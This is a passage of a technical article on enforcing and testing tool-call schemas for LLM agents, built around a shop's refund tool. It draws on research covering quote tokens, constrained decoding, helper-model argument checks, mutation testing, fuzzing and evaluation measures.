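The first test rejects invented tokens and tokens from another customer's conversation. The second prevents the agent from paying a quote after the facts may have changed. The third prevents a double payment when the agent repeats a call, for example after a slow response. `mark_used` has to check and record the use in a single step, or two simultaneous calls could both succeed.

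The server could instead put the quote's details in the token and sign it cryptographically. It could then verify the token without storing the quote, but it would still need a record of used tokens, because the signature stays valid after the first payment.

The server could also enforce the order without a token by checking for a recent quote whenever the agent asks to pay. But a token makes the rule explicit in the schema the model receives, because `pay_refund` requires a value that only `quote_refund` supplies. Tokens don't prevent every repeated refund, though. If the agent requests a second quote for the same lamp, it receives a new valid token, so `quote_refund` has to subtract earlier refunds from the amount available.

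### Microsoft's code words

Meaningless values can also stop a model from adjusting a setting. Microsoft's *Using Codes to Increase Adherence to Prompts* (February 2026) described experiments with a document-search agent. The developers wanted to measure how the number of search results affected quality, so the prompt told the agent to request exactly nine. GPT-4o-mini did so in only 68.4% of 1,135 calls. The developers believe that models adjust parameters such as the number of results because these have a clear meaning and the models try to be helpful.

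They replaced the number with a field named `code` and told the model to set it to `dinosaur`, without explaining the word. A service between the agent and the search engine translated `dinosaur` into nine results, a threshold of 0.3 and vector search, which finds documents with similar meanings. Other words stood for other combinations of settings. The model used the right code in all 1,135 calls, and the method kept working in dozens of later experiments.

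The developers attribute the improvement to the code's lack of meaning, but they didn't test a meaningful code such as `top-k=9`, which would have shown whether meaning matters. An enum whose only value is 9 would also force the right number in strict mode. Unlike a quote token, `dinosaur` is neither secret nor limited to one use, so it doesn't prove that an earlier step happened.

Microsoft recommends codes mainly for experiments. In production, the simplest solution is to set the value on the server and remove the field, as with `submit_refund()`. The team eventually did something similar by switching to a Python function that could supply parameters outside the prompt.

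### Decoding against semantic rules

Researchers have also tried to make decoders enforce more than grammar when generating programs. A grammar can require that every bracket closes, but not that a variable exists or has the right type. This work matters for agents because some tools take a whole script or database query as an argument.

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a decoder for part of TypeScript that blocks any text that cannot lead to a well-typed program. In one example, CodeLlama 34B has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires text. Without the decoder, the model continued with `, 10)`, which is grammatical but doesn't compile. The decoder tracks the variables and their types, and searches for operations that turn the number into text. It finds `.toString()` and allows the model to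 write that instead.

They tested six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on two sets of programming problems. When the models wrote new functions or translated them from Python, the decoder reduced compilation errors by 75.3% on one set and 52.1% on the other. Enforcing the grammar alone, even perfectly, would have removed only 9.0% and 4.9% of these errors. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by a relative 3.5% for new functions and 5.0% for translations. It rose by 37.0% when the task was to repair a program that didn't compile.

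The gains are small because most wrong programs already compiled. On one set, Qwen2.5 32B wrote 636 programs, of which about 130 failed their tests but only 17 failed to compile. Constrained decoding reduced the 17 to 2, and the share of correct programs rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. Mündler and colleagues applied it only when the first attempt had not compiled, so it could not break a working program.

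Type constraints made generation 39.1% slower on one set and 52.1% slower on the other. The decoder also took more than 11,000 lines of Python, although it covers only part of one language. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, names this reimplementation as a drawback, along with the need for access to the model's internals. It instead describes a small program that completes unfinished Rust code so that an ordinary compiler can check it early. This method also works with commercial models. Compared with checking only at the end, it produced fewer programs that failed to compile and more that worked.

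*AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) checks more than types. Its decoder uses an attribute grammar, which attaches facts to each part of a program, such as which variables are in scope, along with rules for calculating those facts. The decoder treats the unwritten parts as unknowns and uses a logic solver to check whether any completion would satisfy the rules. For C programs, the rules forbid dividing by zero, following a null pointer and using a variable before it has a value. In one test, the model had written `assert(arr)`, which stops the program if the pointer `arr` is null, so the decoder allowed it to read from `arr` afterwards. When the researchers deleted that line, the decoder blocked the opening bracket of the read.

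Maghera and colleagues ran the decoder with CodeLlama-13B on 77 tasks. Depending on the sampling temperature, 21.7% to 25.4% of the checks reached the five-second time limit. The solver usually rejected a bad token within two milliseconds, but the median time to approve a good one was between 1.1 and 2.0 seconds. When a check timed out, the decoder accepted the token and relied on a later check of the whole text. If that check failed, the decoder could not go back and find the faulty token. They consider checking every token mostly infeasible and suggest checking at the end of each statement. They do not report how many of the finished programs worked.

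There is little reason to check an ordinary tool call during generation. A refund call is short and has no effect until it is complete, so the server can compare the amount with the payment once, at the end. Checking during generation makes more sense for a long script, where an early mistake can waste everything written after it.

### A helper model that judges arguments

Some rules exist only in a tool's description. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stock-price tool whose `symbol` field accepts any string but whose description asks for a ticker. "Apple Inc." passes the schema, although the tool needs `AAPL`. Gecko is a simulator in which an agent can try out calls before using the real tools. It first applies the schema's rules, then has a helper model compare the arguments with the description and the user's task.

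On a set of single calls from the Berkeley leaderboard, the rules caught every syntactic error. As the helper, GPT-4o caught 71% of the semantic errors, GPT-4.1-nano caught 69% and Qwen-2.5-7B caught 63%. None of the three rejected a correct argument.

The helper makes a judgment, whereas a shape check applies a rule written in advance and always gives the same result for the same arguments. Its instructions are to use common sense and to treat an argument as valid if it is uncertain. The second instruction probably helps explain why the helper raised no false alarms but missed about a third of the errors. Because the helper's result depends on the model and the wording of the prompt, a call that passes may still break the rule.

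Removing both kinds of argument check lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on longer tasks from 72.0% to 70.5%. Removing Gecko's feedback on whether the agent had completed the task lowered accuracy to 61.5%, so feedback on the outcome helped more than checks on the arguments.

A developer can still use a helper model to find rules that belong in the schema. If the helper keeps flagging company names in the `symbol` field, a pattern that forbids spaces and lowercase letters would catch "Apple Inc." every time with almost no computation. The helper might also catch `MSFT` when the user had asked about Apple, because its input includes the user's request. Neither the pattern nor the description would catch that error.

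### Intentions the system does not know

Suppose the customer has bought the same lamp twice, in two orders, and writes only "please refund the lamp". Both orders exist, belong to the customer and contain a lamp, and `quote_refund` will issue a token for either. A schema can include anything recorded in the shop's system, but the system has no record of which lamp the customer means.

*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) states this limit formally. No schema check can reject a wrong call whose arguments are valid for the tool the model has named, because only the user's intention distinguishes it from a correct call. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar limit for the agent. An agent whose lookups return the same results whether one record matches or two will act without asking equally often in both cases.

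The agent then has to ask, and the answer has to distinguish the candidates. In the tests with two customers of the same name, two of the newest models made 14 changes after pointing out that it was unclear which account was meant. Ten of those changes followed an answer that could not identify the right account, and none followed an answer that did.

The shop can let the server verify the customer's answer. `quote_refund` could show the customer the item, the order date and the amount, and issue the token only after the customer presses a confirm button. The agent can't press the button, so a valid token proves that the customer approved that refund. The customer may still not have read the screen, or may have preferred a replacement.

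## Testing a schema with wrong calls

A developer can find out which errors a schema catches by testing it with deliberately wrong calls. Programmers do something similar in mutation testing, which measures how good a program's tests are. They make many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small fault, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and run the tests on every copy. A test "kills" a mutant if it gives a different result than on the original program, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

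The method also works on database schemas, which, like tool schemas, are rules about what data to accept. *Automatic Detection and Removal of Ineffective Mutants* (McMinn, Wright and colleagues, 2019) mutated 34 database schemas with 590 constraints in total. A mutant might lack the rule that usernames must be unique. A test that inserts the same username twice kills this mutant, because the original rejects the second row and the mutant accepts it. An earlier study, *The effectiveness of test coverage criteria for relational database schema integrity constraints* (McMinn, Wright and Kapfhammer), found mutation scores from 12% to 96%, depending on how thoroughly the tests covered the constraints.

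A developer can alter the calls to a tool to see which errors its schema catches. Altering the schema instead shows whether the test calls would reveal a missing rule.

### Altering correct calls

The test starts with correct calls from the tool's log. Someone has to check each one, since a call that ran without an error may still have refunded the wrong order. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) audited one benchmark and found that even its reference calls contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks.

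A program then breaks each call in one defined way. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) uses alterations such as dropping an argument, writing a date in words, and naming a person who isn't in the contacts. The redesigned refund call for 20 dollars, with an emailed notice, has seven fields if you count the nested ones. The program can drop each field or give it the wrong type, which makes 14 altered calls. It can also change the values in six ways:

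- replace the order number with that of another of the customer's orders
- replace the order number with the customer number
- multiply the amount by 100
- widen the refund from partial to full
- choose another valid notice, `none` instead of `email`
- replace the email address with a stranger's

The developer runs all 20 calls through the tool with its effects disabled. The refund function changes nothing until its fifth step, so the test can stop after the fourth:

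```python
def dry_run(call, session):
    try:
        check_schema(call, REFUND_SCHEMA)
    except InputError:
        return "rejected by schema"
    try:
        refund = parse_refund(call["refund"])
        parse_notice(call["notice"])
        order = find_order(call["order_id"], session)
        plan_payment(order, refund)
    except InputError:
        return "rejected later"
    return "accepted"
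```

The schema rejects 14 of the 20 wrong calls (70%) because they have a missing field or a wrong type. Later steps reject two of the six it accepts, one because the customer number matches no order and the other because 2,000 dollars exceeds the payment.

Repeating the test with 50 similar refunds would produce 1,000 altered calls and the same 70%, since the schema checks only their form. Calls that differ in form, such as full refunds and refunds without a notice, are a better choice. Some altered calls may still be correct. If the order contained only the broken item, a full refund and a partial refund of 20 dollars pay the same amount, so the developer should leave out the altered call. In the 2019 database study, useless mutants made up as much as 24% of the total, and removing them changed the mutation score for 33 of the 34 schemas.

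### From 70% to 15%

Suppose the shop reviews a random sample of its agent's calls and finds 200 wrong ones. The production error counts and costs here are invented. The last column gives the average cost of an error if the schema doesn't stop it.

| Error | Altered calls | Rejected by the schema | Errors in production | Cost of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing field | 7 | 7 | 12 | $1 |
| Wrong type | 7 | 7 | 18 | $1 |
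| Another of the customer's orders | 1 | 0 | 60 | $40 |
| Customer number as order number | 1 | 0 | 10 | $1 |
| Amount multiplied by 100 | 1 | 0 | 10 | $1 |
| Full refund instead of partial | 1 | 0 | 50 | $60 |
| No notice | 1 | 0 | 30 | $5 |
| Notice to a stranger | 1 | 0 | 10 | $20 |

The schema rejects 70% of the altered calls but only 15% of the production errors (30 of 200). The test set contains too many malformed calls because every field supplies two of them. Adding a useless required field would raise the score to 73% (16 of 22).

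The catch-rate formula corrects for this by weighting the rejection rate for each kind of error by its share of production errors. Missing fields contribute 6%, wrong types contribute 9%, and the rest contribute nothing. The altered calls are still useful because they supply the rejection rates, even for a schema that isn't in use yet.

The second correction multiplies the number of errors of each kind by their cost:

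share of cost prevented = (n₁c₁r₁ + n₂c₂r₂ + …) / (n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + …)

where n is the number of errors, c the cost of one and r the rejection rate. The 200 errors would cost 5,800 dollars in total, and the schema prevents 30 dollars of that, or 0.5%. This assumes that a malformed call costs only a dollar because later code would stop it anyway. If a library instead converted text such as `"1.250"` into a wrong amount, and each type error cost 100 dollars, the schema would prevent 24% of the total.

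The weights also help the developer decide what to improve. A pattern for order numbers would raise the schema's score from 70% to 75%, but it wouldn't stop any more refunds, because the lookup already rejects customer numbers. An `item` field that the server compares with the order wouldn't change the schema's score on these 20 alterations, but if it caught half of the wrong orders, it would save 1,200 dollars, or 21% of the total cost.

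These weights are only as accurate as the sample. With 200 errors, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 21%. If one call in twenty is wrong, finding 200 errors means reviewing about 4,000 calls. Complaints take less work to collect, but they are biased because few customers complain about receiving too much money.

Mutation testing normally relies on the coupling effect, in which tests that detect simple faults usually detect complicated ones too. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) checked this in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, using 357 real bugs and 230,000 mutants from five Java programs. They found the effect for 73% of the bugs. Another 10% needed new or stronger kinds of mutant, and 17% had no connection to mutants. There is less reason to expect coupling in a tool schema, because a rule that rejects a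 missing order number doesn't help the schema reject an incorrect one. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, recommends basing artificial faults on data about real ones.

### Removing rules from the schema

To test the calls themselves, the developer deletes one rule at a time from the schema and runs the 20 calls again. If the partial variant no longer requires an amount, the call without one passes, and the developer sees the change. But none of the 20 calls contains an unknown field or a negative amount. Deleting the rules against these would change no result, so an accidental deletion would go unnoticed. The developer should add a full refund with an amount and a refund of minus 20 dollars.

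Tests of ordinary requests are particularly bad at detecting a missing restriction. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) made 1,084 mutants of ten multi-agent workflows. Some mutants lacked a handoff between agents, and others lacked a rule barring an agent from using a tool. Because an agent can act differently each time, they ran every test three times and used the majority result, which took 29,601 agent runs in total.

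The study compared three ordinary test suites: a developer's quick checks, random tests, and tests of whether the agents completed their tasks. The best suite scored 71.7% when a change in the agents' tool use and handoffs counted as detection, but only 55.9% when a forbidden tool call was required. The ordinary suites detected just 19% to 28% of the mutants that had lost a restriction. In one workflow, for example, the agent that answers general questions must not change seat bookings. Removing this rule would not change the answers most customers get, so ordinary tests still pass. A suite that tried every permission and restriction detected all the mutants, as expected from its design.

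### Fuzzing agent tools

Altered calls cover only the errors that somebody thought of. Fuzzing looks for others by sending a program many generated inputs and watching for failures. MCP Server Fuzzer, an open-source tool for Model Context Protocol servers, generates tool arguments and protocol messages from the server's schema and has sandbox controls for running them safely. Such a tool can find calls that the schema accepts but the server's code can't handle. It would miss a refund of the wrong order, because its calls don't come from a customer's request.

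*ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuzzer whose tests do start from user requests. Ordinary fuzzing had produced nothing realistic after several hours on an agent tool. ToolFuzz first finds arguments that crash the tool, then has a language model write a request that could lead to them, and gives that request to an agent to see whether the crash happens.

The researchers tried it on 32 public tools and 35 of their own, and it found 41 distinct errors with 3,297 requests. When GPT-4o wrote the test requests instead, it found 38 errors with 28,824 requests or 42 with 20,440, depending on whether it had the tool's code.

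ToolFuzz also looks for wrong results that cause no error, by wording the same request in several ways. A map tool returned nothing for "grocery store near San Jose" but ten results for "supermarket near San Jose, USA". Both queries are valid strings, so a schema would accept either. ToolFuzz reports a problem if the calls differ, the results differ, and the agent's answer conflicts with an expected answer generated by a language model. Of the 1,156 requests it reported, 622 were real failures and 534 were false alarms, so a person has to check its reports. The two simpler methods found only 11 and 15 real failures.

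The shop could use the rewording technique without the rest of the system. A developer could describe one broken lamp in five ways and check that the agent requests the same partial refund each time.

### What to report

A single score would mix failures that need different remedies, so the developer should report four measures separately:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Validity | Share of first attempts that the schema accepts |
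| Argument correctness | Share of accepted calls with the right tool, target and values |
| Abstention | Share of requests needing no tool for which the agent calls none |
| Wrong refusals | Share of correct calls that the schema rejects |

Verma recommends measuring the first three separately. A log of accepted calls contains no wrong refusals, so measuring those requires a different source of calls. A reviewer can pick out the rejected calls that were right in substance. The shop can also collect unusual requests, such as a refund to the giver of a gift, and check whether the schema can express them.

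Checking whether arguments are correct requires comparing them with known values. Gurram replaced one argument in an agent's first call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London, and compared each run with a normal run of the same task. Over 1,085 pairs, with seven older models, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. A program measured these rates by checking the tools, the arguments, the resulting state and the values in the answer. When three language models judged the answers by majority vote, the measured rise was only 2.5 points. The judges had only a description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so they couldn't tell whether the reported temperature was right.

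### Failures hidden by retries

The validity measure counts first attempts because retries can make a poor result look good. Suppose that, out of 100 attempts, a model writes 60 correct calls, 30 malformed ones and 10 that are well formed but wrong. If the agent retries every rejected call until one passes, and the odds stay the same, the result is:

| | Correct | Rejected | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
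| First attempts | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| After retries | 86 | 0 | 14 |

A log that keeps only the last attempt would show 100% validity. Retrying completed 26 more requests correctly, but it also produced four more wrong refunds, which staff might have prevented if the agent had passed the rejected calls to them. Retries would be more likely to be correct with a helpful error message and less likely if the agent guessed.

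The log should therefore keep every attempt. Sigdel and Baral define a separate measure of recovery, the probability that the agent completes its task after making at least one invalid call.

### Testing again after a schema change

Running the altered calls doesn't require a model, so a developer can automate them to run after every code change. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026) recommends also checking at that stage that the declared fields match what the tool's code accepts, since the two can diverge. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026), a study of 833 faults from 473 server projects, gives the example of settings that a server accepts but never enforces.

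A changed schema also needs testing with the model, which may be worse at filling in the new fields. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, success ranged from complete failure to 97% across schemas that allowed exactly the same actions. A sample of about 100 real requests ranked the schemas almost as well as the full set of 2,748, with a correlation of 0.81. Two methods that used no real requests reached only 0.52 and 0.57. For the shop, 100 of its own requests should be enough to reveal a collapse in the success rate, but not a drop of a few percentage points.

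A new model needs the same tests, since a schema that works with one model can fail with another. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents, swaps the model and changes the order of the tools.

The production frequencies also go out of date. After the refund tool's redesign, for example, some calls that would have been contradictory may now be full refunds for customers who wanted 20 dollars back. The old frequencies would underestimate this error, so the shop has to review a new sample once the schema is in use.
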